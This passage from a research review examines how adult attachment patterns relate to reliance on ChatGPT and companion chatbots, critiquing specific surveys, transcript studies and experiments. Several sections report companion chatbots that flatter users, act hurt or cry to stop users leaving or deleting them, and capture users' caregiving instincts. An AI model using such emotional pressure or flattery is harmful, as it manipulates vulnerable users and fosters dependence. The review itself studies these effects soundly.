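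Anxiety was almost uncorrelated with the number of messages people sent (r = .05), though with 105 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.14 to .24. This counts against the idea that preoccupied people use ChatGPT far more than others, but not against the reinforcement loop. Someone who asks six times in one evening whether a partner still loves them, then stays away for a week, may send no more messages than someone who asks for homework help every day. The exports included timestamps, so researchers could look for repeated questions, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the total number of messages.

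Their language analysis may also have missed the most personal messages, because they kept only messages of fewer than 20 words to exclude pasted essays and code. This filter would keep "He hasn't replied, he must be leaving me" but remove a long account of the quarrel behind it.

### Mostly homework

Wang and colleagues also read 200 messages to see what people were asking for. Half came from ten people in the top quarter for attachment anxiety, and half from ten in the top quarter for avoidance.

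| Type of message | High anxiety | High avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Homework and technical help | 59% | 77% |
| Looking for information | 15% | 11% |
| Practical guidance | 13% | 5% |
| Self-expression | 13% | 7% |

Some of the anxious users' self-expressive messages were direct, such as "Can you please love me?" The examples of self-expression from avoidant users include a request to be drawn as a cartoon character, so the 7% overstates how often they discussed their feelings. But each person contributed ten messages, so as few as two people could have written all 13 of the anxious group's self-expressive messages.

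The researchers left out 12 people who were in the top quarter on both scores. This kept the two groups from overlapping, but it also removed the users who most clearly fit the fearful category.

These results provide little evidence about companion use, because most of the messages were requests to a general-purpose assistant for homework help or information. A student who does homework with ChatGPT might confide in a different app. Anxious people may also have used more emotional words only because a few more of their messages were personal. Comparing the two groups' homework questions alone would show whether attachment anxiety affects the wording of those too, but not whether such differences could reveal one user's attachment pattern.

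### Emotional engagement is not dependence

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues write that people with high attachment anxiety show "increased dependence and emotional engagement", but their data support only the claim about emotional engagement. The survey had one item on dependence, "I worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks", and neither attachment score significantly predicted the answers. The coefficient for attachment anxiety was 0.18 (confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.39). The results section reports this correctly.

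The item is also a poor test of emotional dependence because it covers only tasks. The paper marks it as reverse-scored, so it is unclear whether the positive coefficient means more worry or less. A modest link between anxiety and dependence is therefore still possible, but this survey doesn't provide evidence for one.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider anxious users vulnerable, partly because they are more likely to change their behaviour in response to ChatGPT (β = 0.19). But the items behind that score cover writing style, learning new concepts and professional communication, which are quite different from personal decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

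### Interviews with seven students

Lin and Hou asked seven undergraduates at one university about their partners and their use of ChatGPT. The interviewers briefly explained Bartholomew's four patterns, and the students said which fitted them. Three called themselves secure, three avoidant, and one a mixture of the two. Nobody chose the anxious (preoccupied) or fearful description, so the interviews provide no evidence about students with those patterns.

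The secure students described ChatGPT as an addition to the support they already had. One used it to organize their thoughts but would not let it replace conversations with their partner. The avoidant students used it to avoid opening up to other people. One would not normally go to their partner when their emotions were strongest, but could go to the AI at any time. Another admitted they might use it as "a crutch" to avoid being vulnerable with another person.

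The avoidant students' accounts better fit the prediction that dismissing people want closeness without dependence than the prediction that they have no interest in a chatbot's company. But these students also worried about burdening their partners and wanted to seem capable, so some may be closer to the fearful pattern.

A sample this small can show that some people use ChatGPT in a certain way, but not how common that is. If half of all avoidant students shared a habit, a random group of three would still include nobody with that habit one time in eight. The students also chose their attachment style just before they described their chatbot use, which may have led them to give descriptions that matched it. All seven had a partner, so the study left out people who avoid relationships altogether or who turn to ChatGPT because they have nobody else.

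Students in both groups liked that ChatGPT didn't judge them and that they couldn't burden it. Feeling safe with a chatbot is therefore not by itself a sign of insecure attachment.

### Reliance in donated conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 companion chatbot transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after removing those that consisted only of role play. Coders checked each user message for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and for 35 kinds of harm arising from the relationship with the AI.

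At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but in only 9.8% of user messages. The first figure sounds alarming mainly because the list of behaviours is broad. The most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for instance by asking about its "life as a spy". This is felt intimacy at most, and could just be fun. Behaviours closer to emotional dependence or lost human contact were much rarer:

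| Behaviour | Transcripts (of 114) |
|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 |
| Turning to the AI itself for comfort | 16 |
| Letting the AI judge emotional questions | 13 |
| Saying that one doesn't need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages in which coders found any of the 14 behaviours, so an average across users would describe hardly anyone in this sample.

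Coders found harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%), but some of it was slight or depended partly on how harm was defined. One of the 12 was a short chat that became unpleasant over a joke, and another was about a fictional break-up. The list of harms also included "dependency" and "attachment", which helps explain why harm often appeared alongside reliance. The more troubling cases were users who lost confidence in their own judgement or felt they had nobody else to talk to.

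The transcripts could also understate harm. A user who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot. Among the 63 people whose exports had usable timestamps, half of the chat histories covered about two and a half hours or less. Coders can't tell from such a short record whether someone returns night after night, so finding only one case of compulsive return doesn't show that it is rare.

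### Behaviour that resembles an attachment pattern

Nguyen and colleagues did not report attachment scores for these users, but some of them write much as attachment theory would predict. One user, who treated a companion called Alaric as a romantic partner, complained that the poems and flowers had stopped, felt guilty for not making more time for Alaric, and suspected that Alaric no longer cared whether the user came back. This resembles the preoccupied pattern. Yang and Oshio argue that users rarely worry about being abandoned by an AI, and the transcripts mostly support this, since coders found this kind of attachment distress in only two of the 114.

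Teenagers describe similar experiences on Reddit. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts about relationships with chatbots. They used a language model to pick out posts that teenagers had probably written. To protect the writers, they paraphrased the quotations they published.

The table lists behaviours from both studies that resemble one of the insecure patterns, along with other possible reasons for each behaviour.

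| What the user described | Pattern it resembles | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the companion no longer cares (Nguyen and colleagues) | preoccupied | The company may have changed how the companion behaves. |
| Having a panic attack on finding the site down (Namvarpour and colleagues) | preoccupied | The user may have panic attacks for other reasons, or no other help at that moment. |
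| Valuing a carer who never asks for anything back (Namvarpour and colleagues) | dismissing | Someone worn out by other people's demands may want a rest from them. |
| Wanting support without waiting for permission (Namvarpour and colleagues) | dismissing | Most teenagers want more independence from adults. |
| Having good friends but seeing no point in telling them about problems, and wishing to switch off emotions (Nguyen and colleagues) | dismissing or fearful | Depression can make any help seem pointless. |
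| Speaking freely because no real person can judge (Namvarpour and colleagues) | fearful | Secure students value this too, as Lin and Hou found. |
| Describing panic through a role-play scene instead of telling someone (Namvarpour and colleagues) | fearful | Panic is hard to put into words, even for people who trust their friends. |

An attachment pattern shows up across situations and relationships, but one conversation covers only a single situation. In one transcript, a man had just discovered that his wife of 20 years was cheating on him. When he told Replika, it asked for his name, and he became furious and distraught. Many securely attached people would react the same way. To call him preoccupied, we would need to know how he behaves when nothing is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they can't infer users' underlying psychological states from the conversations.

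This problem is even worse in the Reddit posts. The 3,930 posts came from 3,523 authors, so most authors appear only once. One teenager writes about fear of being judged and another about panic during an outage. Read together, the two posts seem to describe one fearful person, but possibly neither author has had both experiences.

A chatbot's behaviour can also make a secure user look insecure. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. The guilt could reflect preoccupied attachment, but some characters act upset when the user is about to go away, and a secure teenager might also feel guilty after being told repeatedly that they were hurting someone.

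Also, Bartholomew's model is meant for adults, and teenagers are still working out how to have close relationships. Even a reliable attachment score for each author would therefore be difficult to interpret in the same way as an adult's.

### Similar uses, different consequences

The Reddit accounts are more useful as evidence of how reliance can harm users. One user talked to a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept using the chatbot instead of revising when exams were close. Grades would not have revealed the harm to a third user, who did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

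Other teenagers used chatbots in ways that brought them closer to people. One practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the courage to confess their feelings to a crush. That teenager and the one who gave up contact with people could both have started out afraid of rejection. If so, knowing their attachment pattern alone would not have predicted which of them would come to harm.

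The posts can't show how often either outcome occurs. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, and gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with attempts to recover. Teenagers who chat with a character briefly and then move on to other activities have little reason to write such a post.

### Getting used to a new chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied relationships with a chatbot from the start, whereas transcripts usually show relationships already under way. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. Nguyen and colleagues later analysed transcripts donated by the same group, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Hwang, Li and colleagues then invited some of these users to talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1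 with brief instructions to listen and respond, and it remembered earlier sessions.

After each session, participants rated the new chatbot on the same scales they had used for their own companion. The "attachment" scale measures the bond with the chatbot, not the person's attachment pattern. The table shows how many points higher participants rated their own companion than the new chatbot on a seven-point scale.

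| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the chatbot | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Seeing it as irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if it were taken away | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues emphasize that people's ratings of the new chatbot and their own grew more alike from the third week, and conclude that companionship can develop quickly. But the new chatbot's ratings for attachment and engagement were mostly recovering from a dip in the second week, which may have come after the novelty wore off. The gap in expected distress, the measure closest to emotional dependence, barely changed. People apparently came to enjoy the new chatbot much as they enjoyed their own, but did not need it as much.

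The recovery may be partly explained by who dropped out. Of the 110 people who began, 84 completed the fourth week, and those less engaged with the chatbot were more likely to leave.

People who rated their own companion highly tended to rate the new one highly too. Attachment theory would predict this, but these people might also just like chatbots or tend to give high ratings, so someone who bonds quickly with a plain chatbot is not necessarily preoccupied. Participants also disclosed more personal things as the weeks went on. Most people open up gradually to someone new, so this does not necessarily show a fearful person cautiously testing whether it is safe to speak.

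The weekly schedule prevented researchers from observing the behaviour that would best distinguish the attachment patterns. Participants could not message the new chatbot ten times a night, or ignore it for a fortnight and then return. If researchers repeated the study with free access and an attachment questionnaire at the start, they could test whether preoccupied people come back more often and whether fearful people alternate between confiding and withdrawing.

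### Do chatbots echo the user's distress?

A chatbot that responds to alarm with more alarm could intensify a preoccupied user's distress. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely companion chatbots follow their users' emotions. The study drew more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, and used software to score the emotions in each message from 0 to 1.

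The chatbots' replies followed the user's mood, but much more closely for pleasant emotions than for unpleasant ones. Each extra point of joy in a user's message went with 0.33 points more joy in the reply, compared with 0.17 for sadness, 0.11 for anger and 0.09 for fear. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users did, and less anger.

These figures don't support Chu and colleagues' claim that chatbots "amplify" users' emotions. If a user's sadness score rises by 0.5, the reply's rises by only about 0.08. Replies to strongly emotional messages were more emotional than the chatbots' own average, but not necessarily more emotional than the messages. On this evidence, an anxious user would usually have received a reply calmer than their own message.

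A calm reply can still be sycophantic if it confirms the user's fear. The study measured whether a chatbot matched the user's emotion, not whether it agreed with the user's beliefs. The screenshots also come from older systems, so current ones may respond differently.

Chu and colleagues describe the people in companion forums as "emotionally avoidant", which readers could easily mistake for Bartholomew's dismissing pattern. They based this description on which other forums the members used. To define healthy and unhealthy coping, for example, they compared a forum for people actively struggling with alcohol to one for people in Alcoholics Anonymous, then placed the companion forums on that scale according to shared membership. No individual took a test of coping or attachment. The companion forums also shared many members with mental health forums. People who post about their problems there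 are asking strangers for support, which a dismissing person would be unlikely to do.

Some behaviour in the screenshots looks more like the fearful pattern. Users flirted with chatbots and sought affection from them, but also swore at and insulted them. A person who wants closeness and is also afraid of it might do both. However, the typical screenshot contained only five messages, so the affection and the insults may come from different people. People also tend to post conversations that will entertain others, and jokes were the most common kind of response to the posts with harmful content. Some of the insults were probably written for that audience.

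## Where findings about human relationships do not carry over to chatbots

Most of what psychologists know about the four patterns comes from relationships in which both people need something. Partners get tired, take offence, expect things in return and can leave. A chatbot can write as if it did these things, but it has no needs, so some findings about couples may not apply to people who confide in chatbots.

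### Partners who tire, object or leave

A chatbot doesn't tire of repeated contact, and Hwang and colleagues note that users needn't worry about it being "annoyed or judgmental" when they contact it often. Coyne thought that people who repeatedly ask others for reassurance provoke rejection. Preoccupied people, who ask for reassurance the most, avoid that rejection with a chatbot, but it also no longer limits how often they ask.

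Both changes may be smaller than they seem, because studies of human relationships have found only a weak link between reassurance seeking and rejection. Partners probably limit reassurance seeking mostly by being asleep, at work or in another room. If so, a chatbot available only at certain hours would restore much of that limit, no matter how patient it was.

A chatbot might also reduce the number of worries a partner has to listen to. If a preoccupied woman takes most of her worries to a chatbot, her husband should, on Coyne's account, have more patience for the few she still brings to him. Researchers could check this by asking husbands. Some might say that their wives have become easier to live with, and others that their wives no longer tell them anything.

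Partners also object, and some leave. Fearful people dread this most, so a companion that cannot reject them should be a particular comfort. But because a human partner is free to leave, staying is evidence that the partner cares. For example, if a partner who cares answers nine in ten late-night calls and one who doesn't care answers three in ten, each answered call triples the odds that the partner cares (0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3). A chatbot answers every time, whether or not anyone cares, so the ratio is 1 and the answer is no evidence of care.

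People seeking comfort are unlikely to consider whether a chatbot's reply shows commitment, and it can soothe them either way. But if people with fearful attachment come to trust others by seeing them stay when they could have left, a year of replies from a chatbot, which can't choose to leave, might calm them without changing what they expect from a friend.

### Praise from something with no motives

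Lemay and Clark found that people who have shown their insecurity discount a partner's kind words because they think the partner is sparing their feelings. A chatbot doesn't have a partner's reasons to do this, such as avoiding an awkward evening or protecting the relationship, so preoccupied and fearful users might believe its praise more readily. But they might also distrust the praise because the company behind the chatbot earns money when people come back, or because they suspect the chatbot flatters everyone, as Hailey did in Armstrong's case report.

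Suspecting a chatbot of flattery should hurt less than suspecting a partner of it, because a partner who praises you insincerely may secretly think badly of you. When a chatbot flatters everyone, its praise is no evidence about you, good or bad. A preoccupied user could dismiss the compliment without feeling rejected, then ask again because they still don't know whether they deserved it.

Researchers could easily adapt Lemay and Clark's experiment by telling half the participants that the chatbot has a note describing them as fragile, then showing everyone the same compliment. If both groups found the compliment equally sincere, the finding about human partners would not carry over to chatbots.

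Dismissing people may react differently. They distrust other people's motives, so they might find it easier to take advice from something that has no motives. This would fit the survey by Zapf and colleagues, in which people high in avoidance relied most on language models for tasks and decisions.

### Obligations and quarrels

In human relationships, people weigh what they put in against what they get out, but Shu and colleagues point out that chatbot users get support while giving almost nothing in return. Dismissing people gain most from this, because depending on someone usually leaves them obligated to that person. They also lose the chance to give support, and in a study of new parents, avoidant husbands became less avoidant when they supported their wives.

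Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, describe how two people or animals bond: each one's behaviour rewards the other, and hormones such as oxytocin help strengthen the tie on both sides. An artificial partner gives the cues that start this process in the user, but it has no such system of its own for the contact to change. Khan and Blagrove leave open whether a bond requires the process to occur in both partners.

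Monti et al. (2026) object to Replika on moral grounds. They argue that it invites or demands emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible", and they consider this a subtle form of dehumanization. They based this argument partly on a study of their own experience with the app, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Quarrels with an AI partner also seem to matter less to people. In *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy*, Shih (2026) gave participants an AI romantic partner for seven days and staged a conflict between them. Participants partly kept the conflict style they had with human partners but made slightly less constructive effort, which Shih calls "script dilution". They often attributed the AI's hurtful or clumsy replies to technical limitations, because it was "just AI".

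People might also make less effort with a human partner they had known for only a week, so the drop in effort may have little to do with AI. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot for two years probably has more to lose.

If the finding holds, it matters most for fearful people, because they expect disagreement to end in rejection. Getting through an argument with a friend could show them that it doesn't have to, but they learn much less from getting through one with "just AI", and they can always delete the conversation instead of apologizing. Preoccupied people may benefit. Collins found that people who fear rejection tend to interpret a partner's lapses as a loss of interest, and a software fault is a less hurtful explanation for a chatbot's lapses.

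### Companions that ask for care

A chatbot has no needs, but some companion chatbots act as if they do. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, written between 2017 and 2021. They found that some users had become emotionally dependent in a way that differs from ordinary overuse of technology. These users engaged in "role-taking", considering Replika's apparent needs and feeling responsible for meeting them.

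Some users knew they were talking to software and still felt obliged to look after it. One felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by the phone. Another told Replika that they were going to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. A third believed that their negativity had "raised" a depressed Replika, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend.

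Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones in these posts, 218 to 144, but Laestadius and colleagues searched for terms such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicide", so contented users would seldom appear. The posts also describe older versions of Replika, which combined a GPT-3 model with scripted dialogue. In Scientific American, Laestadius attributes the risk of dependency to round-the-clock validation, but many of the posts suggest that feeling needed mattered too.

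De Freitas calls this mechanism "caregiving-system capture". In attachment theory, one system makes people seek care when they are upset, and another makes them give care when someone else is. A companion chatbot that pleads with the user not to leave activates both systems, because leaving means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be suffering.

De Freitas derives two predictions that nobody has yet tested. First, strengthening a user's attachment in an experiment, for instance through more personal conversations, should make such pleas more effective. Second, if caring for an AI crowds out caring for people, feeling responsible for the AI should help explain lost human contact even after researchers account for comfort seeking.

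Role-taking seems to fit the preoccupied pattern because it includes wanting to be the centre of a partner's attention. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) describes users as "preoccupied" with getting that attention, though in the everyday sense of the word. People with the dismissing pattern would probably find a clingy chatbot tiresome and stop using it.

Attachment questionnaires measure how people seek care, not how readily they give it. A kind-hearted person could score as secure, with low anxiety and low avoidance, and still feel unable to delete a chatbot that appears to cry. Chatbots that simulate needs may therefore endanger some users whose attachment scores suggest they are safe.

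### Is the bond attachment at all?

If a user's bond with a chatbot isn't attachment, there is less reason to expect findings about clinging and separation to apply to it. Ainsworth distinguished attachment from a wider class of affectional bonds. As Khan and Blagrove summarize the criteria, an affectional bond lasts, matters emotionally and is with a particular figure no one else can replace. The person also wants to stay close to that figure and is distressed by involuntary separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also turns to the figure for comfort and security and uses it as a base from which to explore.

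De Freitas argues that bonds with AI companions qualify as attachments because users show all four of the usual markers of attachment. Khan and Blagrove think researchers have used the word "attachment" too freely and propose stricter tests. The table compares some of De Freitas's evidence with what those tests would require.

| Marker | Evidence De Freitas cites | What a stricter test requires |
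|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Replika users talked to it daily, and some kept it open while they worked. | Users seek contact voluntarily, and go on doing so after the novelty has worn off. |
| Distress at separation | Users expressed sadness and longing after updates changed their companion. | The distress follows an actual interruption, not an imagined one. |
| Turning to it in distress | Talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. | Under stress, users seek out their own companion in preference to a similar one. |
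| Using it as a base | Students given a wellness companion felt more connected to their university. | Users persist longer at a hard task when their own companion is available, but not when a similar one is. |

Khan and Blagrove applied their procedure to the research by De Freitas and colleagues on companion updates and classified the bond as an "affectional tie", which is less than an attachment. The users were clearly distressed by a real loss, but nobody had offered them a matched alternative. Because Khan and Blagrove distinguish "not tested" from "tested and not met", their classification leaves open whether some users are attached.

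The requirement that an attachment figure be particular and irreplaceable is the hardest to apply to software. Khan and Blagrove suggest offering people their own agent, their own agent without its memory of them, an identical agent with that memory copied in, and an identical agent without it. Someone with a selective bond should prefer the original even to the copy with its memories. That preference makes sense for a robot. After Sony stopped supporting its robot dog Aibo in 2014, some owners paid a repair firm to keep their own dog running instead of buying a newer one.

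A chatbot has no body to repair. If a company moves a companion to another server with all its memories intact, the user can't tell, and it is unclear what preferring "the original" would mean. A fairer test would compare a companion that remembers the user with an identical one that doesn't. But some people would choose the one that remembers them just to avoid explaining everything again, as they would rather keep a phone that already has their contacts.

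Hwang and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they had companion users try a new chatbot. The users expected to miss it less than their own companion. But the new chatbot also had a plainer personality, so the users may have preferred the personality they were used to rather than that particular companion.

Of the four markers of attachment, the secure base has the weakest evidence but matters most for questions of harm. A user who wants to be close to the companion, misses it and turns to it when upset shows the other three. If the companion never helps them face anything else, it is a safe haven but not a secure base, which could easily happen with a preoccupied user. An experiment that measured only how comforting the companion was would not detect that the secure base was missing.

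### Objects, celebrities, pets and people

In the same June 2026 paper, De Freitas also claims that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they should produce unusually strong attachment because they combine features that other attachment figures have only in part. In the table comparing these figures, "yes" means that the feature is at least partly present, and "sentient" means that people see the figure as having a mind.

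| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Empathetic | | | | yes | yes |
| Available | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Sentient | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Validating | | | | yes | yes |
| Non-judgmental | | | yes | | yes |
| Elicits caregiving | | | yes | yes | yes |

AI companions have all seven features, pets and humans have five each, and objects and celebrities have one each. This result depends heavily on which features are listed. Humans would score higher if the list included touch, a shared circle of friends or having chosen to stay. Some entries are also debatable. For example, objects are not marked as non-judgmental, although they cannot judge anyone.

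De Freitas's evidence on the strength of the bond is mixed. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet, although pets lack two of the seven features. The number of features therefore doesn't predict how strongly people will grieve.

ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships, so constant availability and a validating manner aren't enough to make most people form a strong bond with a chatbot. Replika users had chosen an app designed for companionship, and those who never came to like it had probably stopped using it before the survey.

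### When the company ends the relationship

Human partners can leave, but a company cannot change their personalities overnight, as it can with a companion chatbot. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from the app. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that users then described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, users held digital funerals.

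Changes to general-purpose chatbots can cause similar distress. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested, and within days it restored the older model for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after the GPT-5 launch and the Replika change. Both changes upset people, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was gone altogether. In both groups, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for its return.

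Forum posts can't show how many users felt this way. One change removed a sexual feature, while the other replaced a whole model. The stronger reaction among Replika users may therefore not be due entirely to a stronger bond.

Character.AI's users faced weeks of uncertainty about whether the platform would survive. On 12 October 2026 the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the platform was still running but would close if no suitable buyer was found. Seven weeks later, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration and would keep the platform running. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the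 sale covers 21 million user accounts, and state regulators were still opposing it ahead of a court hearing in December.

Nobody seems to have measured these users' attachment patterns, so any account of them rests on theory. De Freitas suggests that disruptive updates can make users anxious about a companion, as inconsistent care from a person can. Khan and Blagrove compare abrupt changes to a child being frightened by the person it runs to for comfort. That conflict between wanting closeness and fearing it is nearer to the fearful pattern.

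How a preoccupied user reacts to a change in their chatbot may depend on whether they know that the company caused it. Laestadius and colleagues mention someone who hadn't heard about a Replika update and concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. They learned otherwise by reading the forum. A user who fears rejection could take any unexplained change of tone personally, so a clear announcement might prevent some of the harm, even if it couldn't prevent the grief.

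Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought a change in their companion was reversible got stuck in cycles of trying to fix it. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. The attempts to fix the companion resemble how anxiously attached people try to win back a partner after a break-up. But trying to reverse a change in software is often sensible, and many securely attached people would do the same.

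Khan and Blagrove note that losing a companion chatbot differs from most human losses in that it is sudden, affects every user at once, and causes grief that other people rarely take seriously. This description fits the Replika change better than the Character.AI bankruptcy, where users had weeks to export their data and say goodbye. When thousands of users lose their companions at once, they can also support one another, as the Soulmate funerals suggest. Users with a dismissing attachment pattern may benefit least from this support, since they would have to admit to strangers that they were upset.

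### Older one-sided bonds

Long before chatbots existed, people formed bonds with figures that didn't need them. Those bonds may be a better guide to people's bonds with chatbots than couples' relationships are, and researchers know more about which attachment patterns go with them than about which go with chatbot bonds.

The best-studied case is the parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a media figure such as a celebrity or fictional character. Cole and Leets (1999) asked students about their favourite television personality and sorted the students by Hazan and Shaver's three attachment styles. Anxious-ambivalent students, who correspond to Bartholomew's preoccupied pattern, formed the strongest bonds, followed by secure students and then avoidant students. Rain et al. (2016) list five studies, including this one, that link attachment anxiety to stronger bonds with television characters.

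Most chatbot surveys find that anxiety goes with a stronger bond, but the results for fearful people conflict. The students who bonded least with television personalities were probably fearful, since they had Hazan and Shaver's avoidant style, which corresponds to the fearful pattern. Yet in a survey by Zapf and colleagues, fearful people scored highest on treating a language model as a companion, perhaps because a chatbot, unlike a newsreader, can respond to a secret. The television result may not be robust, since MacNeill (2021) found no significant effect of avoidance, or of anxiety and avoidance combined, in exploratory analyses of bonds with media figures.

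The kind of character also matters. PsyPost's *People with insecure attachment are more likely to form illusory parasocial relationships* (2021) describes a study by Rain and Mar in which anxiously attached people's favourite characters were more invested in relationships, while avoidant people's favourites were more independent. On a platform with thousands of characters, preoccupied users might therefore choose devoted characters and dismissing users aloof ones. A survey that measures only how close users feel to "the chatbot" would miss this difference.

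Like a companion chatbot, God is available at any hour and never tires of requests. Khan and Blagrove cite work by Granqvist and colleagues, who argue that believers' relationships with God meet the definition of attachment, even though God is neither physically present nor visibly responsive. A chatbot's lack of a body therefore does not rule out attachment. But believers usually expect God to judge them and ask something of them, and an agreeable chatbot does neither.

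Studies of who bonds with God give different results depending on whether they question people once or follow them over time. Lee Kirkpatrick found in the 1990s that people with positive views of self and others had a warmer image of God at any one time. Over the following months, however, people with a negative view of self tended to grow closer to God. Chatbot researchers could be missing a similar pattern, because nearly all their studies of attachment survey people only once. Preoccupied and fearful people may be turning to chatbots gradually, even where a single survey finds no difference between attachment patterns.

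Pets have needs, so they are a better model for chatbots that prompt users to care for them. Khan and Blagrove cite research in which people wanted to be near their pets as much as near their fathers or siblings. They also cite an experiment in which a dog helped reduce stress in insecurely attached boys, but the experiment included no secure children, so it can't show which attachment pattern benefits most. Shu and colleagues describe nursing-home residents who became about as attached to a robot dog as to a living one, although they gave the robot a lower social status. This suggests that people may form strong bonds with something that has no real needs, at least when they have few other companions.

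People can become attached to objects, which need nothing and offer nothing back. In 2012 experiments that De Freitas cites, Keefer and colleagues found that people became more attached to their belongings when reminded that those close to them could be unreliable. Preoccupied people worry about this much of the time, so they should be especially drawn to a dependable substitute. However, in the nearest experiment on AI, Gillath and colleagues found that heightened attachment anxiety lowered trust, though they studied AI in general rather than a familiar companion.

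## What an attachment score can predict about one user

Surveys and experiments compare groups, but a therapist, a parent or a chatbot company usually wants to know about one person. Even if preoccupied users are harmed much more often than others, any one of them will probably not be harmed.

### A worked example

Nobody has a good estimate of how many users come to harm, or of how much the preoccupied pattern raises the risk. The following inputs are therefore assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic:

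- 5% of all users come to harm.
- 20% of users are preoccupied.
- Being preoccupied triples the odds of harm.

The 20% matches the share of adults whom Wang and colleagues describe as anxiously attached. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let q be the share of preoccupied users who come to harm, and p the share of everyone else:

q/(1 − q) = 3 × p/(1 − p)

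0.2q + 0.8p = 0.05

The first equation gives q = 3p/(1 + 2p). Putting this into the second gives 1.6p² + 1.3p − 0.05 = 0, so p is about 0.037 and q about 0.103. Among 1,000 users, that means:

| | Come to harm | Don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupied | 21 | 179 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 29 | 771 | 800 |
| All users | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 10% of preoccupied users come to harm, compared with 3.7% of other users. But about 59% of the people who come to harm (29.4 of 50 before rounding) are not preoccupied, because that group is four times as large. A company that warned only preoccupied users would miss most of the people who come to harm, and about nine in ten of its warnings would go to people who don't.

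A stronger link would change this less than one might expect. Even if only preoccupied users came to harm, that would be 50 of the 200, or a quarter of them.

Tripled odds are compatible with the surveys. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of .21 between attachment anxiety and dependence. If scores are normally distributed, that would give the most anxious fifth of users about twice other users' odds of being among the most dependent 5%. Heng and Zhang's correlation of .475 with problematic use would give them nearly six times the odds. Neither survey measured harm, so the true figure for harm could be lower than both.

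Whether a 10% risk justifies a safeguard depends on how much it benefits someone who would otherwise come to harm (B) and how much it burdens someone who would not (C). Using it on preoccupied users is worthwhile if 0.103 × B is greater than 0.897 × C, so B must be more than about 9 times C. For everyone else, B must be more than about 26 times C. The attachment score therefore affects the decision only when B is between about 9 and 26 times C. If a small pop-up helps a person in trouble 100 times as much as it annoys anyone else, every user should get it, regardless of score. A preoccupied score would not justify locking someone's account if the lock helps only three times as much as it hurts.

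### What attachment adds to other predictors

Companies and researchers could also use other information about a user, some of which is easier to collect than an attachment score.

| Predictor | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. | Someone can depend on ten minutes a day, or talk for hours and lose nothing. |
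| Trust in the chatbot | The same trial linked trust to dependence and problematic use. | Hailey, in Armstrong's case report, kept consulting a chatbot she suspected of flattery. |
| Earlier companion use | It shows that a person has already sought this kind of company. | In the donated companion transcripts, five of 114 contained most of the messages suggesting overreliance. |
| Loneliness | Liu and colleagues found that it correlated with dependence as strongly as attachment anxiety did. | It can be a result of chatbot use as well as a cause. |
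| Seeing AI as human | In the Dublin Business School thesis, it predicted dependence somewhat better than attachment anxiety did. | Anxious people may see AI as human because they want company. |

One clear advantage of attachment is that researchers can measure it before someone first opens a chatbot. Time spent with a particular chatbot and trust in it exist only after use begins, when they may already be part of the problem.

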